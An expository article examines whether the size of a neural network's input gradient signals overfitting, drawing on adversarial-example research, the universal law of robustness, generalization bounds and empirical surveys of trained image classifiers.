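# Input gradient size as a sign of overfitting, and the effect of reducing it

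## What an input gradient is, and why it might reveal overfitting

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into cats and dogs. A neural network classifier receives each picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel and colour, and returns a probability for every category. Engineers train it by adjusting its weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct category. The loss depends on the picture as well as on the weights, and its derivative with respect to the picture is the input gradient. The input gradient has one entry for each number in the picture, giving the rate at which the loss changes when that number changes and the rest stay fixed.

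Some researchers read a large input gradient as a sign that the network has learned its training examples too closely. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace this idea to Drucker and LeCun, who argued in 1991 that making a classifier slightly less sensitive to changes in its input should help it on new data. The idea became more influential after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could change the answers of the best image networks. However, a picture altered to mislead one network often misleads another trained separately. This counts against the idea, because errors that come from the accidents of one training sample should not carry over to another network.

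### Overfitting in two senses

Overfitting means fitting peculiarities of the training sample that do not hold for new data from the same source. *Interpretable and Frugal Learning Systems Employing Multiresolution Pyramids and Volterra Kernels* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which the model fits "sample-specific variations in the training set" and so does poorly on data outside it. In practice, the word covers two things that can occur separately.

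Overfitting can refer to the generalization gap, which is accuracy on the training data minus accuracy on held-out test data, or to the memorising of label noise. Large datasets contain wrong labels, such as a photograph of a dog labelled "cat". Nothing in the picture justifies that label, so a network that returns "cat" has memorised the example. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) describes overfitting in the second sense, as learning too much noise along with the wanted features.

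Suppose 5% of the training labels are wrong, and a network reproduces every one of them but answers correctly everywhere else. It scores 100% on the training data and 100% on new pictures with correct labels, so the gap between training and test accuracy is zero. On new pictures with the same 5% error rate, it scores about 95% and the gap is five points, although the network has memorised the same noise in both cases. A gap can also appear when every label is correct. If all the cats in a small sample happen to face left, a network may learn to rely on that direction and be less accurate on new cats.

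Practitioners usually watch for a third pattern, in which the training loss keeps falling while the loss on held-out data stalls or rises. Accuracy can still improve when this happens. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained image networks whose cross-entropy on the test set began to rise at around the 40th pass through the data, while the share of test images they misclassified kept falling. Confident mistakes add heavily to cross-entropy, so a network can make fewer mistakes and still have a higher loss if it grows more confident in the ones that remain. Whether such a network is overfitting depends on whether one measures errors or loss, and the same ambiguity affects gradient measurements.

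### From a small change to a larger loss

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. Adding a faint pattern computed from the network's gradient changed the classification to a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

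The computation is short. Write x for the picture, δ for the change to it, and g for the input gradient at x. For a small enough change the loss is close to a straight-line approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

where d is the number of entries in the picture. The attacker wants the sum on the right to be as large as possible within some limit on δ, and the answer depends on the limit.

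If each entry may change by at most ε, the attacker can maximise each term separately, because each depends on only one entry. The attacker does this by moving the entry up by ε where its derivative is positive and down by ε where it is negative. Each term then contributes ε times the absolute value of its derivative, so the loss rises by about ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), which is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. If instead the total length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), may be at most ε, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d is at most ε times the gradient's L2 norm. The sum reaches that value when δ has length ε and points in the same direction as g.

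The recipe for the per-entry limit is the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

The sign step needs one gradient computation, about as much work as a single training step on that picture. It is strong because its small effects on many entries add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries. If every derivative has size 0.01 and ε is 0.01, the sign step raises the loss by about 0.31. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel, typically leaving about 0.006, some 55 times less. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat this alignment with the gradient as the defining mark of adversarial noise, and it explains why a network can withstand heavy random static yet fail on a much fainter pattern.

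*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports how well the single step worked against networks of its day on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each pixel could change by a quarter of the range between black and white, which leaves the digits legible to people. A shallow linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A deeper network, of a kind that misclassifies about 1% of ordinary test digits, misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

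Later attacks did better, so these figures show what one step achieves rather than how fragile the networks were. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) recomputed the straight-line approximation after each small move and stopped as soon as the label changed. On one network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, this method needed changes averaging 2.3% of the picture's length as a vector of pixel values, against 12% for the sign method. Part of that difference comes from measuring total length, because the sign step is the best choice only under a per-pixel limit. The usual attack is now projected gradient descent, which takes many small gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one.

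Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the straight-line approximation on CIFAR-10. They trained many copies of one architecture with different methods for keeping gradients small, then attacked each copy using projected gradient descent with perturbations of half a percent of the pixel range. A network's average gradient norm almost determined the proportion of pictures on which the attack succeeded, whichever training method was used. The L1 and L2 norms rose and fell together almost exactly, so the choice between them hardly affected how the networks ranked. These results are good evidence that the approximation holds for very small changes and for networks that differ only in their training.

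### Gradients of the loss, the logits and the probabilities

Papers on this subject use "gradient" or "sensitivity" for several quantities, and their results do not always agree. A network's final layer produces a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, and the loss is computed from those probabilities. The quantities differ because one can differentiate the logits, the probabilities or the loss with respect to the input.

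The loss gradient is a single list of numbers, and computing it requires the correct label. Attackers use it, and *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2018) calls a gradient used this way an adversarial gradient. The logit Jacobian is a table of derivatives, with one row for each class, that shows how every logit responds to every entry in the picture. The probability Jacobian is the same kind of table for the probabilities, and neither table requires a label. Researchers usually summarise a table by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) shows that under small random noise, the average squared change in the output is proportional to the squared norm. The norm therefore describes the average case, whereas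 the loss gradient describes the worst direction an attacker could choose.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the link between the loss gradient and the logits. In compact form it is

∇L = Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ) ∇zᵢ

where zᵢ is the logit for class i, pᵢ is its probability, and tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The bracket is the predicted probability minus the label. When the network gives the correct class a probability near 1, every bracket is near 0, and the loss gradient almost vanishes however steep the logits are. On a computer it can round to exactly zero.

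Since the loss L is minus the logarithm of p, the probability the network assigns to the correct class, the gradient of p equals −p∇L. The two gradients have nearly the same size when the network is confident and correct, because p is close to 1. When it is confident but wrong, p is close to 0, so the gradient of p nearly vanishes while the loss gradient stays large. Novak and colleagues saw this in trained networks, where the probability Jacobians of some misclassified test pictures were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

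Studies disagree on whether the logit Jacobian or the probability Jacobian better predicts performance on new data. Novak and colleagues, who studied networks with only fully connected layers, say in a footnote that the logit version predicted test performance less well, but they don't show the comparison. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the reverse in four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, where the correlation with test loss was 0.41 for the logit Jacobian and 0.12 for the probability Jacobian. They attribute the difference to the softmax, whose derivative is tiny for confident predictions even when these are wrong, so a bad network can look stable.

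However, Novak and colleagues mostly compared sensitivity with the gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues compared it with the cross-entropy on test data. Forouzesh and colleagues point out that dividing all the logits by a constant lowers both the test loss and the logit sensitivity without changing accuracy. Some of the correlation they found may therefore reflect only the overall scale of the logits.

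### A two-class example

The effect of scale is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two classes. It computes one logit, z = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and gives the positive class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The boundary between the classes is the set of points where z is 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the shortest distance from a point to this boundary as |z|/‖w‖, the size of the logit divided by the L2 norm of the weights. For a point whose true class is positive, the loss gradient is (p − 1)w.

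Suppose the weights have norm 5 and a positive point has logit 4.6. Its probability is about 0.99, so the loss gradient has norm of about 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, and the distance to the boundary is 4.6/5 = 0.92. Doubling every weight and the constant raises the logit to 9.2 and the probability to about 0.9999. The loss gradient drops about fiftyfold, to 0.001, but the distance is 9.2/10, which is still 0.92. No point changes class, and an attacker needs the same change to the input as before.

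The table adds a point on the wrong side of the boundary, also a true positive but with logit −4.6.

| Point and weight norm | Probability of correct class | Loss gradient | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the logit | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, 5 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Correctly classified, 10 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.92 |
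| Misclassified, 5 | 0.01 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Misclassified, 10 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.92 |

Doubling the weights makes the gradient of the probability about fifty times smaller, so the classifier looks more stable by that measure. But it also doubles the gradient of the logit, which makes the classifier look less stable. Whether the loss gradient grows or shrinks depends on the input at which it is measured.

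The example also shows the limits of the first-order formula. Moving the correctly classified point 0.92 units to the boundary raises its loss from 0.01 to 0.69. The formula predicts a rise of 0.92 × 0.05, which is less than a tenth of the actual rise. After the doubling, its prediction is too small by a factor of more than 700. The loss curve is nearly flat where the classifier is confident and gets steeper toward the boundary, so the gradient at the starting point accounts for only a small part of the increase.

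*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) claims that images with larger loss gradients are more vulnerable to attack. This is true of the correctly classified points within one linear classifier, because those with larger loss gradients lie nearer the boundary. As the doubling shows, the claim can fail completely when comparing two classifiers.

The same problem occurs in real networks. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 network whose logits were so large that the loss gradient was zero in almost every entry. Projected gradient descent had little success against it. When they divided the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decisions, the attack began to work. The small gradients had made the network look more robust than it was. Croce and Hein then proposed a new loss for attacks that uses a ratio of differences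 between logits, so rescaling the logits doesn't affect it.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, ordinary training can lower the loss further just by scaling up the logits. This shrinks the loss gradient at the training points even if the decision boundary does not improve. A very small gradient on the training data may therefore mean only that the network fits those data confidently, which a badly overfitted network also does.

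Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training went on, the average norm of the loss gradient fell on the training data but rose on the test data. They concluded that gradient properties generalize poorly. Scale alone might produce this divergence, so it may not be a direct sign of overfitting. In the table, the doubling reduces the gradient at the correctly classified point and increases it at the misclassified one. A training set that the network has fitted perfectly contains only correctly classified points, while a test set also contains some misclassified ones, whose large gradients dominate the average. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* also notes that a nonlinear network can overfit in one region of its input space while underfitting in another, which a single average hides. To interpret a gradient measurement, one therefore needs to know which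 gradient the researchers took and at which points.

### Two explanations of a large gradient

If a network has large gradients near ordinary test pictures, by a measure that allows for scale, one explanation is that it has fitted its training examples too closely. To give every example its assigned label, including the odd and mislabelled ones, the network has to change its answer over short distances, so the function it computes must be steep in places. Yu and colleagues draw the decision boundary of an ordinarily trained network as full of "peaks and valleys" that stray from the correct one, though the drawing is an illustration rather than a measurement. Goodfellow (2016) labels a sketch of this kind "Adversarial Examples from Overfitting" in the lecture slides *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*. If this explanation is right, the bends in the boundary should depend on which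 examples were in the training sample, so networks trained on different data should have different weak spots, and smoothing out the bends should improve accuracy on new data.

The rival explanation is that the network responds strongly to something that other networks also learn. Goodfellow suggests one candidate on the next slide, "Excessive Linearity". Even a linear decision boundary can lie close to most images, because tiny changes to thousands of pixel values add up. Another candidate is the non-robust feature, a pattern that predicts the label on new data but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. In either case, a network could have a large gradient with a small generalization gap and no memorised noise. Separately trained networks would share vulnerabilities because they had learned much the same thing, and shrinking the gradient could lower test accuracy by removing some useful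 responses to the input.

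## What has been proved about gradients and memorised noise

A large gradient reveals overfitting only if overfitting produces large gradients and other causes do not. Theorists have proved that memorising noise can force a function to be steep, and that small enough gradients guarantee good results on new data. But they have also proved that small changes to the input can greatly change the outputs of random, untrained networks, which have not fitted anything.

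### How fitting noise can force a steep function

If two training points are 0.5 apart and labelled 0 and 1, a function that fits both exactly rises by 1 over a distance of 0.5. Its average slope between them is 2, so its slope must be at least 2 somewhere between them. If the label 1 was a mistake, a flat function would have been correct, and the slope exists only because the function memorised the mistake. The function's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change between any two points, must also be at least 2.

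This argument needs points that lie close together, as many points in a bounded region of few dimensions must. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) uses this crowding to prove a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows like n^(1/d) for n points in d dimensions, whatever their distribution. For 60,000 points in 10 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 3. For the MNIST digit set, which has 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, it is about 1.01, so crowding hardly constrains the function.

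In high dimensions, memorising does not need steep slopes. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives a simple construction. Points drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 are very likely to be at least 1 apart, provided their number is no more than a fixed power of the dimension. Put a smooth bump at each point, as high as that point's label, and the sum of the bumps fits every label, right or wrong, with slopes of order 1. Storing the position and label of every training point takes n(d + 1) parameters, and the paper's main theorem shows that a fit with slopes this small needs essentially that many.

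### The universal law of robustness

The theorem concerns n training examples with inputs in d dimensions and labels between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise with average variance σ², so even the best possible predictor has an average squared error of σ² on new data. If the correct labels are all −1 or 1 and chance flips 5% of them, σ² is 0.19. A function whose squared error on the training data falls below σ² by some margin ε must have adapted to the noise in those particular labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved that, with high probability, every such function in a family with p parameters has

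Lip(f) ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Memorising the noise with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas fitting n labels without regard to smoothness takes only about n.

The proof assumes that the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L, the probability that f(x) differs from its average by more than t must be at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where d is the input dimension and c is a constant. Roughly, a smooth function of a high-dimensional random input takes nearly the same value for almost all inputs. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 and inputs spread evenly over a sphere both satisfy this condition. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, whose components could represent the categories in a dataset.

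We can now bound the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data, fits random labels of −1 and 1. Since the function is nearly constant, it can't often be close to both values. For at least one of the two labels, the chance that the function matches it at a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common, the chance of matching all n labels is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. The expected number that fit the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless L² is at least nd/p.

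This explains why a larger p allows smoother memorising. Each smooth function has a tiny chance of matching the noise, but a larger family contains more smooth functions, so one of them is more likely to match. The bump construction shows the same trade-off. With fewer than nd parameters, one can first project the inputs onto p/n dimensions and store only the projected positions. Projection brings the points closer together, so the bumps have to be narrower and steeper, with slopes of about √(nd/p). For MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels, this quantity is 28 with 60,000 parameters, about 9 with 600,000, and 1 with 47 million.

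Bubeck and Sellke also assume that the parameters have limited size and that the function changes smoothly with them. Some such restriction is necessary, because a single number with enough digits could encode a whole dataset. They construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits at least three quarters of a set of random labels while keeping a moderate Lipschitz constant. The restriction may be unnecessary for two-layer networks. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that the law holds for these networks with weights of any size. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) reports that Shmalo proved the conjecture in July 2026 for piecewise-linear activation functions, up to one logarithmic factor.

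Isoperimetry matters more for real data, because nobody has shown that photographs satisfy it. Without it, Wu, Huang and Zhang could prove only a lower bound of order √(n/p), without the factor of d. That bound isn't useful for networks with more parameters than training examples, which include most image networks. Peter recovers the original rate under weaker conditions, which allow distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian's and dependent sequences of data, but he still assumes that smooth functions concentrate around their averages.

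The constants are also too small for the law to give useful numbers. Peter states them for the basic theorem without trying to optimise them, and his lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is √(nd/p) multiplied by ε/512 and reduced further by a logarithm. With 5% flipped labels and an exact fit, ε is 0.19, and his conditions require about 650,000 training examples for 95% confidence. For 784 dimensions and as many parameters as examples, the lower bound is then at most 0.01. This is no constraint, because any function that takes the values −1 and 1 at two inputs at most 2 apart has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

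Bubeck and Sellke therefore use the law as a guide to scale and compare it with experiments by Madry and colleagues, whose MNIST networks withstood attacks once they had between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. If the digits effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions rather than 784, nd is between one and ten million. The ranges overlap, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative". The experiments measured accuracy under attack on test images, not the Lipschitz constant, and the effective dimension is a guess with a tenfold range.

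Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a network is smooth, even where the law applies. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues on models that train only the last layer of a random network. These models stay fragile at any size, by the measure of sensitivity used in that work. A different model, which approximates a network whose weights barely move during training, reaches the smoothness the law permits once it has about nd parameters.

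### Steep slopes that no measurement would find

The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, including regions that contain no pictures. Researchers looking for overfitting usually measure gradients at training or test pictures, and the law of robustness does not constrain those gradients. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the noisy labels while its expected squared gradient at a random input is exponentially small.

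The bump function memorises every label, yet its input gradients are nearly zero on both the training set and the test set. It is flat at the training points because each one sits at the top of a smooth bump. It is also flat away from the bumps, where almost all new inputs fall. On a sphere in 784 dimensions, the bumps around 60,000 training points together cover less than one part in 10⁴⁰ of the surface, so a new random input will practically never land on one.

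Whether this memorising does harm depends on the function beneath the bumps. If the function is zero away from the bumps, it has learned nothing and fails on new inputs. If the bumps are added to the correct function and fit only the label errors, predictions on new inputs are almost always right, and the gradients there are those of the correct function. Both functions memorise the same noise in the same way, so the size of the bumps cannot show whether the memorising is harmful.

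More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a related result about smooth functions under attack. Suppose a function fits its training labels exactly, has Lipschitz constant L, and faces an attacker who can move each input by a distance ρ. The attacker can change the output by at most Lρ, so the average squared error on the training data under attack is at most (Lρ)². On new data the error is at least σ², because new labels carry fresh noise that no function can predict. The difference between the two errors is therefore at least

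σ² − (Lρ)².

With 5% flipped labels, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.01 and the test error is at least 0.19. Smoothness guarantees this gap, because a smooth function keeps its low training error under attack. The gap is in squared error against noisy test labels, so the function may still be right about new inputs with correct labels, like the network in the earlier example that memorised wrong labels but was right everywhere else.

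### Guarantees from small gradients

Drucker and LeCun hoped that lower sensitivity to the input would improve results on new data. Smoothness alone cannot guarantee this, because the bump function is smooth and may have learned nothing. The available theorems add conditions on the number of parameters or on how the data are spread out, and whether their results are useful depends on these conditions.

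Bubeck and Sellke obtain one guarantee by reversing their argument. If every function in a family with p parameters has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the difference between average loss on the training data and on new data is at most of order L·√(p/(nd)), plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images with d = 3,072 entries each. With constants and logarithms ignored, the main term for a network with 11 million parameters is about 0.27L, so L must be below about 4 for the bound to be under 1. The bound also requires isoperimetry. It is the same for every network in the family, because it has to hold for the worst one.

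A second approach counts regions of the input space instead of parameters. Xu and Mannor (2012), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide all possible labelled examples into K cells. They call a learning algorithm robust if the loss at a training example is close to the loss at any other example in the same cell. The training data then reveal how well the algorithm does in every cell that they reach, and the remaining uncertainty is about how often new examples fall in each cell. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and vary by at most ε within a cell, the gap between training loss and expected loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

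ε + √((2K·ln 2 + 2·ln(1/δ))/n).

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, use the Jacobian to decide how large the cells can be. Suppose a network classifies a training picture correctly, and the correct logit exceeds every other logit by at least m. Let J be the largest spectral norm of the logit Jacobian, which is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a small change of input. Moving the picture by a distance r changes the difference between two logits by at most √2·J·r, so the classification stays the same within a distance of

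γ = m/(√2·J).

If every cell is narrower than γ and contains examples of only one class, all the examples in a cell with a training picture share the correct classification. The loss (0 for a correct answer, 1 for a mistake) doesn't vary there, so ε is zero. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change γ, because γ is a ratio of logits to logit slopes. This avoids the scale problem that makes raw gradient sizes hard to compare between networks.

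The network's depth and number of weights affect the bound only through J. The bound also depends on the number of cells, which grows like (1/γ)^k for data on a k-dimensional surface. Halving the Jacobian while keeping the margins fixed divides the number of cells by 2^k, so smaller gradients improve the bound considerably.

The number of cells, K, is usually very large. With 60,000 training examples, the square root exceeds 1 once K passes about 43,000, and a bound above 1 on an error rate is uninformative. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that the MNIST digits vary in slightly more than 10 dimensions. Dividing each of 10 dimensions into just three parts gives 59,049 cells, and this number must still be multiplied by the ten classes. The argument also requires J to hold along the whole path between a training picture and its neighbours, whereas experimenters usually measure the Jacobian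 only at the pictures themselves. The argument supports the direction of Drucker and LeCun's claim, but it can't predict the test accuracy of a realistic image network.

### Why ordinary training might keep gradients small

These guarantees don't explain why training would produce a function with small gradients. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) derives one reason from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method. SGD repeatedly picks a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. If the loss curves too sharply around a solution, each step overshoots and the weights move away again. SGD can therefore settle only at solutions where small changes to the weights don't change the output too much.

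Ma and Ying carry this over from weights to inputs. The first layer of a network multiplies the input x by a matrix of weights W₁, so a small change to x has the same effect on the product W₁x as some small change to W₁. This gives

‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) · ‖∇_W₁ f‖

where f is the network's output, a single number in their analysis. If W₁ is not too large and x not too small, an output that is insensitive to the weights is also insensitive to the input. They confirmed the connection in a fully connected network trained on small pictures of clothing and in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Across solutions found with different settings, the two kinds of gradient rose and fell together. Larger steps and smaller batches led to smaller gradients of both kinds, as the theory predicts.

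In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying the first layer by ten and dividing the second by ten makes the bound ten times weaker without changing the function. Ma and Ying reply that SGD keeps successive layers roughly in balance. In their clothing network, the norm of the first layer grew from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps and then barely changed over the next 30,000.

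The theorem about new data assumes that nearly every test input lies within a distance δ of some training input and that the network fits the training data exactly. If neither the network's output nor the correct function changes quickly over that distance, the prediction must be nearly right. The theorem also requires that the output's sensitivity to the weights stay bounded when the weights move slightly, and that the labels be noiseless and come from a function with bounded slope. Because it excludes noisy labels, the theorem describes how SGD might generalise from correct labels but leaves open what happens to the gradients when some labels are wrong, which is the case that matters most for memorising.

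The bound is also too loose to be useful. In the simplest version, stability limits the average squared gradient with respect to the weights to 2w/η, where w is the number of weights and η is the step size. With a million weights and a step size of 0.1, the root-mean-square gradient can be as large as about 4,500. Ma and Ying's more refined version depends less on w, but its bound on the test error contains the factor 2d · (2B/η) · δ², where B is the batch size. For 784 pixels, a batch of 20 and a step size of 0.1, this is about 630,000·δ². Unless the remaining factors are very small, test pictures would have to lie within about a thousandth of a unit of training pictures for the bound to be useful. The experiments are better evidence than the bound that SGD's settings affect input gradients, but they show a correlation across training runs and do not test whether the small gradients cause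 better generalization.

### Large gradients in networks that have learned nothing

Before training, a network's weights are random and have not been fitted to any data, so the network cannot have overfitted. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that such networks are still vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, and that this vulnerability increases with image size.

The argument starts from a single unit that adds up d pixel values, each multiplied by a random weight. Engineers usually give the weights a variance of 1/d, so a typical weight has size 1/√d and the sum stays about the same size whatever d is. An attacker who changes every pixel value by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the sum by about ε/√d per value, or ε√d in total. Going from 32 by 32 colour images to 256 by 256 multiplies d by 64 and the effect of the attack by 8. At ε = 0.01, the change in output rises from about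 0.4 to 3.5, while the output itself stays around 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had predicted growth in proportion to d because they had not allowed for the weights shrinking as d grows.

The same result holds for deep networks. The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the logit, where each active path contributes the product of its weights. With the usual starting weights, a unit with m inputs has weights of variance 2/m, and its ReLU blocks the signal about half the time. Each unit on a path therefore contributes a factor of 1/m to the expected square of that path's contribution. Wider layers reduce the contribution of each path but create more paths, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the expected squared derivative is 1/d whatever the depth or width.

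The L2 norm of the logit's gradient, its total length, is therefore about 1 at every image size. The L1 norm, which determines the damage from a change of fixed size per pixel, grows with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that the limit on the total length of the attacker's change should also grow with √d, because a change that is equally faint on every pixel becomes longer as pixels are added. With that adjustment, both norms imply the same growth in vulnerability.

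Their proof makes the approximation that ReLUs block signals independently of the weights. Later proofs that small changes can alter the outputs of random networks do not rely on this approximation. Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random networks whose layers get narrower from input to output. They showed that for most such networks and most inputs x, a change of length of order ‖x‖/√d is enough to flip the output, and that following the gradient finds it. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to a much wider range of layer widths, for networks of fixed depth. They traced the vulnerability to these networks being close to linear over short distances. Some limit on depth is necessary, because they also found very deep random networks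 that compute nearly constant functions.

These theorems refute the claim that large gradients always come from overfitting. They do not show where a trained network's gradients come from, because training could in principle replace the random weights with very different ones.

### Whether the dimension effect survives training

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues concede that their assumptions about the weights fail once training begins, so they rely on experiments for trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and attacks succeeded more often on the larger images. But test accuracy did not depend on image size, which is hard to reconcile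 with the view that gradient size measures overfitting.

Other researchers attribute the effect of dimension to the data. Gilmer et al. and Shafahi et al. derived it from assumptions about how inputs spread through space, and their results apply to any classifier on such data. Simon-Gabriel et al. object that photographs do not spread out in this way, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution increases. Their experiment with enlarged images supports this objection. A network could average each block of copied pixels and then proceed as it would with the original image, which would keep the L1 norm of the gradient the same whatever the image size, but ordinary training does not find this solution.

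Copied pixels may exaggerate the problem, however. In a fully connected first layer, training gives the same adjustment to all the weights attached to identical pixels, so the random initial differences between those weights remain unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, removes them. The copies always match in the training images, but an attacker can change each one separately. In real high-resolution photographs, neighbouring pixels differ slightly, so training has some chance to correct the weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 by 256 pixels, shrunk to make the smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on image size in much the same way.

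The dependence on image size also weakens under adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. As the attacks used in training became stronger, gradients on the enlarged images grew more slowly with image size, until the dependence almost vanished. Accuracy held up at first and began to fall at about that point. The square-root law is therefore a tendency of ordinary training from the usual starting weights, and adversarial training can largely remove it.

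Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the difference between gradients on test images and on training images grew with √d, which could still favour an explanation by overfitting. They suggest that networks keep gradients small near their training points but return to the behaviour of random weights elsewhere. The gradients, rather than the predictions, would then be failing to generalize. However, the misclassified test images could also explain the growth. If the logit gradients grow with √d everywhere while the number of mistakes stays the same, the difference in loss gradients will also grow with √d. Comparing logit gradients on the two sets, with the overall scale of the logits held fixed, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

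## Gradient size and the generalization gap across trained networks

The theorems don't establish whether trained networks with larger gradients do worse on new data. In 2018, Novak and colleagues compared gradient size with performance on new data across a very large number of trained networks and found a clear correlation. The correlation is hard to interpret because their measure depends on a network's confidence as well as its steepness, and because a change in training can affect both gradients and test accuracy without one causing the other.

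### A survey of fully connected networks

Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 categories. The networks had between 2 and 65 layers and between 1 and 65,536 units per layer. They also differed in activation function, optimizer, learning rate, batch size and the size of their starting weights, and some were trained on random labels. For the main comparison, they kept only the 2,160 CIFAR-10 networks that classified every training picture correctly and the 2,097 CIFAR-100 networks that reached at least 99.9% training accuracy.

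Restricting the comparison to networks with 100% training accuracy makes the generalization gap equal to the error rate on test pictures. It also removes networks that did badly because they were too small to fit the data. For each remaining network, Novak and colleagues averaged the Frobenius norm of the probability Jacobian over 10,000 test pictures.

Networks with a larger average norm had a larger gap. The same pattern appeared in smaller surveys that included the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Novak and colleagues show the pattern in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. Parameter count and training loss, two more familiar indicators, did poorly on CIFAR-10. The best network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the data, and its training loss was many orders of magnitude higher than that of some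 networks with larger gaps.

The result depends on where one measures the gradient. In a separate experiment on MNIST, Novak and colleagues followed closed loops through the space of possible images. The Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each digit on loops that passed through three training digits, but stayed roughly constant on loops through random locations far from any real digit.

### Four paired comparisons

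Because many settings varied at once across the survey, Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. In each of four kinds of comparison, the network with the smaller generalization gap usually had the smaller Jacobian norm.

The first comparison was between networks trained on correct labels and networks trained on random ones. Random labels are unpredictable, so a network that memorises them in CIFAR-10 gets about 10% of test pictures right and has a generalization gap of about 90 points. These networks had larger Jacobians than their partners trained on correct labels. This is the most direct support for the idea that memorising noise makes a function steep, but it compares only the two extremes. Experiments that vary the amount of noise give a fuller picture.

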